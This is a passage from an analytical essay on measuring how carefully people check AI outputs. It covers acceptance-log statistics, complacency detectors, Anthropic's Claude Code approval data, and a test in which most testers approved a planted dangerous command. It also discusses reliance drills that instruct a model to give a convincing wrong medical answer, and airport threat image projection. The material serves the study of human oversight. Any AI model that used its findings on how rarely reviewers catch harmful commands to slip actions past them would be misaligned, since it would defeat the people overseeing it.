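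Agents carry out a task in many steps, so the time lost to a mistake also depends on when the user finds it. A user who checks only at the end may have to search the whole history for the first error and have the agent redo everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated the schedule of checks that minimises the expected time for the whole task. In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents both with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

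A schedule like this can leave several steps in a row unchecked, so the share of steps a user approved would be a poor measure of her supervision. The model assumes that a user who looks at a mistake will recognise it, but in Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

Whether people count as complacent can depend on the choice of costs. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned a cost to the way people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in that model did not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas in the rule above a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile. Although people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently overall by the model's standard, the paper treats their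 improvement over time as evidence against complacency.

### Why the optimum is hard to know

But people rarely know the AI's error rate. They learn it mainly by checking, so someone who stops checking loses the main way to find out whether stopping was justified. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who get accurate information about the AI only when they verify an answer. Unverified use gives them a noisier impression that is biased toward optimism.

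Even a good deal of checking provides less evidence than one might expect. For the $500 settlement letters, skipping the check makes sense only if the error rate is below 0.25%. To have reasonable evidence of that, a reviewer who never missed an error would have to check about 1,200 letters without finding one. (At an error rate of 0.25%, a run that long would occur about 5% of the time.) People act on far less evidence. Aerossurance describes railway workers near Doncaster, England, who had a near miss in 2015 when they walked back along a line without stopping the trains. They had done so earlier that day without incident and assumed it would be fine.

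Errors also cluster. The 2% average could combine an error rate of 0.5% on routine letters, which make up 90% of the total, with a rate of 15.5% on unusual ones. If every mistake costs $20, a full check saves only $0.32 on an average letter but $2.48 on an unusual one. A reviewer who read only the unusual letters would accept most letters without a full check and still be following the rule. A reviewer who skipped the unusual ones too, because the average error rate looked low, would be checking too little.

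Stakes also vary, and people may disagree about whose losses count. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs. If checking takes up the reviewer's lunch break and a mistake would hurt the customer, the reviewer's best choice may be to check much less than the company or the customer would want.

The effort of checking, *c*, can change too, partly because of the person's own earlier choices. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found AI-written code harder to review as they wrote less code themselves. They also had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts. A higher *c* makes less checking look optimal, so applying the rule strictly could excuse people for losing familiarity with their own work.

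These objections make the exact optimum hard to find, but an auditor doesn't always need it. The settlement letters would be worth checking even if their error rate were only a seventh of the assumed 2%. The difficult cases are those where the expected benefit of checking is close to the effort it takes, and an honest auditor would leave them undecided.

Laboratory researchers can get much closer to identifying complacency, because they know what information a proper check requires. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people supervise a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and measured how much information they looked at to verify its recommendations. Participants checked too little, and those who followed false advice tended to have checked least. Exposing people to rare failures of the aid during training made them check significantly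 more.

An office could do the same by listing the files a reviewer needs to open for each kind of letter and logging whether she opens them. This would come much closer to measuring checking than an acceptance rate does.

### What fifty acceptances are worth

Suppose an AI system is right 97% of the time. A careful reviewer accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one, while a careless one accepts everything. Before looking at a reviewer's log, an analyst estimates a 30% chance that the reviewer is careless.

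A careless reviewer accepts every output, and a careful one accepts each with probability 0.97, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that she is careless by 1/0.97, or about 1.03. Fifty acceptances in a row multiply the odds by about 4.6, raising them from 30 to 70, or 0.43, to about 1.97. The probability that she is careless is then about 66%, which leaves about a one in three chance that she checked every output properly.

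Even careful reviewers miss some errors. If a careful reviewer misses one error in five, she accepts 97.6% of outputs (the 97% that are right and 0.6% that are wrong), which makes ordinary acceptances even weaker evidence of complacency.

| What the analyst sees | Odds of carelessness multiplied by | A 30% probability becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One acceptance, correctness unknown | 1.02 | 30.5% |
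| Fifty acceptances, correctness unknown | 3.4 | 59% |
| Any number of acceptances, all known to be right | 1 | 30% |
| One acceptance, known to be wrong | 5 | 68% |

One accepted error provides as much evidence as about 66 ordinary acceptances, or about 53 if the analyst scores ordinary acceptances at the flawless reviewer's 97%. A company would therefore learn more about its reviewers from finding a few errors in the work they reviewed than from storing thousands of accept events.

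Fifty acceptances are evidence of carelessness only because at least one of the accepted outputs probably contained an error. If an auditor rereads all 50 outputs and finds them correct, the probability of carelessness should go back to 30%, as in the third row of the table.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each reviewer behaves the same way throughout. If the AI's errors come in bursts, 50 acceptances during a week with few errors are weaker evidence about the reviewer than the table implies. The calculation estimates carelessness, meaning that the person checks nothing. Carelessness is complacency only if the outputs were worth checking, which has to be judged separately.

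### When most flags are wrong

A detector that combines acceptances with timing, file access and everything else in the log could still mislead a manager. The warning system described earlier flagged 80% of complacent reviewers and 10% of everyone else, so most of its warnings were false when 5% of reviewers were complacent. Most would still be false if 10% were complacent. Among 1,000 reviewers, such a detector would flag 80 of the 100 who were complacent and 90 of the other 900, so only 47% of its 170 flags would be correct.

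A manager who hears that the detector "catches 80%" could easily conclude that a flagged employee is 80% likely to be complacent. That confuses the chance that a complacent employee is flagged with the chance that a flagged employee is complacent. A manager who acted on that conclusion would be overrelying on the detector. Mikhaylova and colleagues attribute overreliance on AI to a related mistake, base-rate neglect, in which people accept the system's suggestion without considering how common the condition is.

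For 90% of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1% while still catching 80% of complacent people. Alternatively, the 170 flagged people could take a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would correctly confirm 64 complacent people and wrongly confirm 9 others, so 88% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two tests together would miss 36 of the 100 complacent people. A second model trained on the same log would be a poor choice for the second test, because it would probably mistake the same careful people for complacent ones.

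Running the detector daily makes the problem of false alarms worse. If they fall at random, a careful person has an 88% chance of at least one flag in 20 working days. If some harmless habit triggers them instead, the same people might be flagged day after day, and a manager would probably take the repetition as confirmation that they are complacent.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

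Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a real trend. It examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

An analyst who saw only this trend might conclude that people become complacent with practice. But interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

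Anthropic, which sells the product, interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

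The same figures are compatible with a loss of care. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, people provided missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, those users correct the agent or supply context in about 3% of turns. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each action. Someone who changes the default may only be setting up the tool to suit them.

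The published rates also don't show whether the same sessions contributed to both trends. More than half of the most experienced users' sessions didn't use full automatic approval. The additional interruptions might have come mostly from those sessions, while nobody watched the rest. The curves don't show that individuals changed, either. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from everyone else from the start.

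More detailed data could separate the two explanations:

| What to measure | Expected if the method changed | Expected if care declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interruptions in automatically approved sessions | Common | Rare, with most in other sessions |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent makes a mistake | Unrelated to mistakes |
| Review after the agent finishes | Users read the changes and run tests | Users accept the result as it stands |
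| Errors left in finished work of similar difficulty | No more than before | More than before |

The last of these matters most, and an analyst should follow the same users over time. Interventions can fall because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Planted errors would test care more directly. Examples include a controlled study of 1,053 developers and a dangerous command that the programmer Simon Willison has discussed.

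By the rule above, a user who can easily undo an action has less reason to approve it in advance. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of actions) than for the simplest ones (87%). If complex tasks have more errors, that is the opposite of what the rule implies, although Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures come from a Claude model's classifications, which tended to overstate human involvement.

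Developers who approve a coding agent's actions without close review may still review its code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An analyst who saw only the approval log would have mistaken many of these careful code reviewers for people who don't check.

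Unread approvals can still cause harm. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards won't catch everything. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Awareness evidently isn't enough to ensure close review, though people who hand over more work to agents may also hear about more incidents. The answers are self-reports, and "at least one type" covers everyone from developers who approve harmless file reads without looking to those who never read a command.

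### False alarms and misses

Easy work is probably the most common cause of false alarms, because the AI makes fewer mistakes on it and people need to check less. A model that applies the same expected override rate to everyone will flag whoever gets the simple claims. Differences in skill also cause false alarms, since an expert may need only a few seconds for a check that takes a beginner minutes.

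Some people check an AI's work outside the tool that records their approvals. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said they gave agents "unrestricted" autonomy on prototypes and other new software with few ties to existing code, though they valued reviewing afterwards whether the software worked. Their approval logs would contain almost no evidence of human judgement. Linking those logs to test runs and later corrections would reveal some of these checks.

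Time pressure makes it debatable whether frequent acceptance is complacency. A reviewer with 200 letters and four hours can give a two-minute check to at most 120 of them. If she reads the settlement letters and lets 80 acknowledgements through, she has used her time well. If all 200 are settlement letters, 80 will go out without the check their stakes warrant, whatever she does. A detector would correctly flag the missing checks, but a warning to pay more attention wouldn't help, because the checks would take another two hours and forty minutes and so require more staff or fewer letters.

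Acceptance is also weak evidence of complacency when the person has no authority to refuse. Suppose a clerk needs a supervisor's signature to reject a recommendation, and the supervisor always sides with the AI. The clerk may read every file, object by phone and then press accept. An analyst should find out what happens to rejections in that office before treating their absence as evidence that the clerk is complacent.

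Detectors also miss complacent people for other reasons, the simplest of which is the token override. If reviewers learn that an unbroken run of acceptances attracts attention, a careless one can reject an occasional output at random. If she rejects 3 in 100 and the AI is right 97% of the time, her acceptance rate will match a flawless reviewer's. Over 1,000 outputs, both will reject 30, but the flawless reviewer will catch all 30 errors, while the careless one will catch about one and let about 29 through.

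Analyzing how often she accepts outputs cannot reveal her complacency. Rereading the 30 outputs she rejected would, because nearly all of them would turn out to be fine. This audit takes little time because rejections are rare, and it would also reveal overrides made on a hunch. Superficial edits are harder to detect. A reviewer who changes "Dear Mr Jones" to "Hello Mr Jones" in every letter leaves a record of active editing, even if she never looked at the amounts.

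People may also check one part of a system's output and neglect another. For example, a reviewer who once caught the AI misspelling a customer's name might check every name afterwards but never the sums. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm, and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms became less complacent about alarms, but no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses. A single complacency score for each person would average the two and could hide the neglected part.

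## Testing the estimates with planted errors

A company could plant a wrong name in one AI-drafted letter and a wrong sum in another to find out whether a reviewer checks the names but neglects the sums. This is the most direct behavioural test of checking, because the company knows in advance which output is wrong and what a proper check would find. One accepted planted error also provides as much evidence as dozens of ordinary acceptances.

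A reviewer who misses the wrong sum may still have checked it, so a low detection rate might only mean that the error was hard to see. To estimate how many reviewers checked, the company could ask a comparison group to search the same letters for errors. If 80% of that group finds the wrong sum, but only 20% of reviewers find it in their normal work, then about a quarter of the reviewers (20/80) checked it properly. This assumes that a check works equally well in both settings.

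### How to build the test

Airports have tested their baggage screeners with planted threats for at least twenty years. In threat image projection, the software adds a prerecorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the threat was a projection.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out how these systems must work. Its rules, as they stood in January 2020, would carry over to an office fairly easily:

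| Rule for airports | Equivalent for AI-drafted letters |
| --- | --- |
| Threats appear all over the image, not in a fixed position | Errors appear in random letters, and in names, dates and sums |
| Nothing warns the screener that a false threat is coming | The draft arrives in the usual way and at the usual speed |
| The projections don't impair the X-ray equipment | The software stops the letter before it reaches a customer |
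| A message follows each hit or miss | The reviewer soon learns what the error was |
| Screeners shouldn't see the same prepared bag image twice in 12 months | The company doesn't reuse an error on the same reviewer |

The planted error should also be indisputable, such as a wrong policy number rather than a slightly cold tone. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

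*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar routine for AI at work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and watches whether the user follows it. An investigator can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one example, the researchers told GPT-4o Mini to give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question about a heart sound. The model named a narrowed valve as the cause, when the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers, and added a short, plausible explanation.

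Hunter and colleagues also imagine doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. As a drill, the system would plant a small but important medical error in about one draft in a thousand and block any attempt to send that draft. Doctors could suspend the drills when an email was urgent. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Their paper is a proposal and has no results.

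### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports both approval rates from ordinary use and a test with a planted error. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it submitted for approval. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts.

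Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be right, but most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users may reject a plan, which proposes how to do the work, simply because they prefer another approach. The contrast between prompts and plans shows that people don't approve everything, but not how well they read the prompts.

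Planted errors provide better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

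Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The figure was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points, so detection was clearly very low in this group. An approval rate could not have shown this, because one missed command barely changes the rate for a session with dozens of prompts.

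The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret. Anthropic says the swap came "partway through each session", but doesn't say whether its position was random. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If the swap came after a fixed time, say 30 minutes, testers who approved prompts without reading them would have got through more prompts by then. The group with 50 or more prompts would therefore contain more people who were careless from the start, and its detection rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but randomly assigning the command to an early or a late prompt would test it much better. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

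There are other reasons not to generalise from the 13.6%. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and a check is worth less when a mistake does less harm, so some of them may have reasonably paid little attention. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. It isn't clear which effect was larger. The testers were also a different population from the users who approved 97% of prompts, so we can't conclude that those users miss 86% of dangerous commands.

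Testing each person once gives very little information about individuals. The result would be the same whether 13.6% of people always caught such commands and the rest never did, or everyone caught them 13.6% of the time. An employer would want to know which, because training particular people would make sense only in the first case.

Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it benefited if human review looked bad. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks, but he readily accepted that people tire of confirming actions.

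scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* offers a rough comparison from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught 66.3% of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, so most people can apparently recognise such a command when they are looking for one. That makes it more likely that many of Anthropic's testers weren't really looking.

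The comparison is loose because the players were volunteers and the commands were different. Players also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of the time a command that only cleared out old build files. Someone who denied every command would have caught every threat, so a detection rate needs to be reported with a false alarm rate.

### False threats in passengers' bags

People can do much better than 13.6% even when threats are fairly rare. Airports typically project images of threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) cites detection rates of about 80% and 90% from earlier studies and found 88% at the airport it examined. But screeners are trained to look for these items and get feedback every time, whereas someone approving an agent's commands is usually trying to get another job done.

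Airports can also check whether performance on planted threats carries over to real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests.

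Screeners who were better at spotting projected threats were also better at finding real items, but the relationship was modest. A detection rate one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of passing a covert test by nearly 1.5, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. Screeners also caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch less than 90% of real items.

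Buser and colleagues found that they needed about 100 projected threats per screener for a usable first indication of who was better, and more for decisions with consequences for the individual. A doctor who sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day, with an error planted in one of every thousand, would take about 20 years to reach 100. Drills that rare can be used to measure a department's overall detection rate, but not to rank its doctors.

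### Predicting who will miss an error

Planted errors can also test the statistical models that estimate reliance or checking from a trace. An analyst would fit a model on ordinary work, leave it unchanged, and then use it just before a planted error appears to predict the chance that the person will miss it. The prediction must not use any later data, because people who find an error usually spend time correcting it, and that extra time would partly reveal the outcome.

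The analyst should then report calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether the predicted chances match what happens. For example, about 70% of people with a 70% predicted chance of missing the error should miss it. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed the error had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who caught it, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

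Suppose a model predicts that 500 reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error and another 500 each have a 70% chance. If 150 people in the lower-risk group and 350 in the higher-risk group miss it, calibration is perfect and discrimination is 0.70. Now suppose an easier error is planted for another 1,000 reviewers with the same split of predictions, and only 10% of the lower-risk group and 30% of the higher-risk group miss it. Discrimination falls slightly, to 0.66, but the predictions are now far too high. A manager could still use them to decide whose work to sample, but not to tell an employee that he misses 70% of errors.

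A model can also be well calibrated and useless. If it had given each of Anthropic's testers an 86.4% chance of missing the command, its average prediction would have been exactly right, but nobody could have used it to tell which testers needed help.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* shows why the people in the test, and some of the tasks, should be new to the model.

This 2026 paper describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found errors faster with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy hardly changed. A model trained on data from the old interface to score short checks as poor would have wrongly shown a decline in the quality of checking.

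The analyst should also compare the model with simpler predictors, such as each person's acceptance rate, their skill and the difficulty of the error. If those predict equally well, the more detailed trace adds nothing. One planted error per person is enough for this comparison, because the analyst is judging the model across many people. Anthropic's experiment would have suited this comparison well if the company had also reported whether the time testers spent on earlier prompts predicted who would catch the command.

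*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining traces with planted errors. In the study, 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, failed a visible check on another, and on the remaining one contained a "silent" defect that passed the checks but broke a task requirement. The researchers recorded typing, mouse movements, gaze and heart measurements.

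Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved it (62% compared with 43%), which fits the idea that careful reading looks like inactivity in a log. Gaze did not reliably distinguish the two outcomes, and the heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish them at all.

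But these figures cover the whole task, including any time spent fixing the defect, so some of the extra minutes and pauses probably came after the participant had found it. The researchers compared outcomes within the same 36 people and didn't predict misses by new people. Two of every three tasks began with faulty code, which is far from ordinary use. Results also varied with the choice of defect, and participants resolved 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. Some participants who missed a defect had tried to check, but they ran tests that couldn't expose it or misread the evidence.

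Buser and colleagues had the large sample and realistic outcome that this study lacks. However, they predicted detection from earlier detection rather than from ordinary behaviour such as timing, and they averaged each screener's results from the six months before and after a covert test. A true forecast would use only the earlier results. The chatbot study that found five patterns of copying, scrolling and pausing also used planted errors, but it didn't include a predictive model. None of these studies used the full design.

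### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors may increase the vigilance they are supposed to measure. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first-round results, the share of silent defects participants resolved rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may account for some of the increase.

An employer may welcome the extra alertness that planted errors cause. Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images partly to keep screeners alert, since people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. But the alertness complicates measurement, because the detection rate then describes people who have learned to expect tests, and that rate may fall if the tests stop. An analyst can avoid much of this problem by using only each person's first planted error, or by explaining the planted errors only after the study ends.

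The extra vigilance may also be brief. In the same experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so the difference is a reason to test whether vigilance fades, but weak evidence that it does.

Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial that could properly measure the effect of drills. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions. One group would work without AI, a second would use AI, and a third would use AI and also receive one or two deliberately wrong answers, followed by feedback. If the third group followed bad advice less often on the remaining questions, the drills would have worked. If its overall score fell, the students had probably become too suspicious of good advice.

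Planted errors could also damage trust between staff and their employer. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people may become anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. They recommend explaining each drill afterwards and giving at most a warning for a first miss. It would also help to tell staff that drills happen, without saying when, as airports do. These precautions are sensible, but there are no data yet on whether they protect morale. They will be less convincing to staff who face serious consequences for a miss. At many European airports, for example, screeners with low scores must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the scores.

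Planted errors can also distort people's view of the AI. If an AI system makes a mistake in 2% of letters, adding errors to another 0.1% will hardly change a reviewer's impression. Adding them at the 2.9% rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied would more than double the errors she sees, and she might then check more than the AI's real error rate justifies. The explanation reviewers get afterwards should therefore make clear which mistakes were the AI's own.

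Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. In the 2022 airport study, screeners judged that 34% of projected images contained an unlikely scene or a visible flaw, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse or a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. A screener could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much this matters by showing 83 screeners 600 of these images, mixed with images that contained no threat. Screeners found threats more easily when the threats were at an odd angle to the other items, but not when they seemed to pass through objects. The researchers estimated that removing the odd angles would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. This suggests that the flaws have little effect, but the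 estimate doesn't cover the unlikely scenes, which were at least as common.

An AI system told to make a mistake may likewise make one that is unusually blatant or unusually well defended. A company could avoid this by replanting mistakes the AI really made in earlier letters. It should take them from letters that an auditor reread in full, because the mistakes that reviewers caught at the time were probably easier to spot.

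## Comparing the estimates with what people say about their trust

Planted errors take work to prepare, and a reviewer may see only a few in a year. Asking people what they think of the AI is much easier. Many researchers do this during or after an experiment and compare the answers with what people did. The comparison is hard to interpret because someone can report high trust and still check everything.

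### What the questionnaires contain

The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI dates from 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, describes the work behind it. The questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12, while others report trust and distrust separately.

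Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly, and only separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. A combined score can hide a difference that matters for complacency. Someone who finds a tool both useful and alarming might give every statement a 6, which averages to 4.3 after the distrust statements are reverse-scored. A colleague with no strong opinion who gives every statement a 4 would score 4.0. Their scores are nearly the same, but the first person's alarm gives her a reason to check the tool's work, and her colleague has no such reason.

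Expert reviewers in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) also criticise how the questionnaire was made. Its developers tested single words, turned them into statements without reporting how, and may never have tested the statements.

Twelve statements are too many to rate every few minutes, so researchers who want to follow trust during a task often use one question. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) asked drivers in a simulator "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times per 15-minute drive. Drivers answered aloud, from 1 to 7. A single question can detect a drop in trust seconds after a failure, but it is less precise than a longer scale and doesn't show the reasons for the rating.

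*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) presents the questionnaire closest to measuring complacency, intended to replace a scale from the early 1990s. The questionnaire's ten statements form two scales, one about using automation to reduce work ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload") and one about monitoring ("Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time").

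Researchers often measure a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. Alpha cannot be calculated for a single question because there are no other answers to compare it with. Among 475 online workers, alpha was 0.84 for the workload scale and 0.77 for the monitoring scale, but below 0.40 for three of the four parts of the older questionnaire.

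Merritt and colleagues also asked people how often they would monitor automation in situations such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. People who thought monitoring less necessary said they would do less of it (a correlation of −0.38), while the workload scale was almost unrelated to the answers (−0.07). This only weakly supports using the monitoring scale, because the same people gave both sets of answers in the same survey and nobody observed any monitoring. The answers also hint that people monitor less than they think they should. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 4.0 that one should pay attention to how an automated aid performs, but 3.25 that one is likely to watch carefully for errors when busy.

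### A general tendency and a momentary opinion

Merritt and colleagues' scales measure a lasting disposition that a person brings to any machine, while Ebinger and colleagues asked about one system at one moment. The two are related but distinct. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants' general propensity to trust and the system's reliability both predicted how much the 75 participants trusted the system after 40 trials.

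A disposition might help explain why one reviewer generally checks less than another, but it can't explain why the same reviewer checks well at nine o'clock and badly at eleven, since her answers about trust would be the same at both times. Even for differences between reviewers, general trust seems to be a poor guide. Propensity to trust machines correlated 0.56 with Merritt and colleagues' workload scale but only 0.16 with their monitoring scale.

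### How closely trust and behaviour match

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both trust and "dependence", the paper's word for using automation or following its advice. The correlation across people was quite low on average. The figures are in an earlier version of the review, in Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023). Patton found 14 relevant articles and lists 25 correlations from ten of them. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, with an average of 0.15, though the dissertation's discussion gives 0.13, and weighting the listed figures by number of participants gives about 0.16. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in dependence.

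Some of the spread comes from tiny samples. The 0.71 and a correlation of −0.16 in the same article each came from six people. The largest study, with 360 people, found correlations of 0.30 for automation that did less of the work and 0.09 for automation that did more. The average may also be slightly too high, because one article reported a significant correlation for one kind of dependence but left out the non-significant figure for another.

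In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. So if a new version of an AI system makes fewer mistakes, people's trust in it may grow much more than their dependence on it, and an analyst who inferred trust from the log would underestimate the change in trust.

Reliance can also change while reported trust stays the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, then showed them an automated aid's answer and let them change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust ratings, collected every ten images, stayed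 flat in both groups. The switch fraction tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. The difference between these trends was significant, though neither trend was significant on its own.

A switch fraction can change like this even if the person's way of deciding stays the same. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time. She is less sure of herself when she is wrong, so she switches in 40% of disagreements where her first answer was wrong and in 20% where it was right. With an aid that is right half the time, her switch fraction is 26%. With a perfect aid, it rises to 40% because she disagrees with the aid only when she is wrong, and an analyst could easily mistake the rise for growing trust.

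### Trust and where people look

Looking at the automated task is a form of checking, so its link with trust is more relevant to complacency than the link between trust and acceptance. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring measured by eye movements, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less. Trust would account for about 10% of the differences in monitoring.

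That figure comes from two studies, with 35 and 6 people. Patton left out a study of 45 people, with a correlation of +0.35, in which participants could open extra information before deciding whether to accept the automation's suggestion. The reason given was that opening and understanding information takes more effort than a glance. The average is −0.14 with that study included. The distinction is fair, but an insurance reviewer opening a customer's file is doing something much closer to the task in the excluded study than to glancing at a gauge.

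In the NASA paper *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments and also found that people with higher trust looked less often at the automated task. This held only for trust in how well the system performs, not for trust based on how it works or why its makers built it. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in how predictably people's eyes moved between displays. But they reanalysed data that Sato's group had already collected, so this isn't independent confirmation. A company that uses a questionnaire to learn about checking should at least ask how accurate people think the AI is, rather than whether they like it or believe its makers mean well.

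### Studies with language models

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of language-model advice, found a stronger link than Patton's average. Trust scores correlated 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. But the paper also reports negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.35, within each of three explanation conditions. Both results could be true only if differences between the conditions accounted for roughly half the variation in trust and in agreement. That seems unlikely, so one of the results may contain a mistake, and the 0.425 needs replication.

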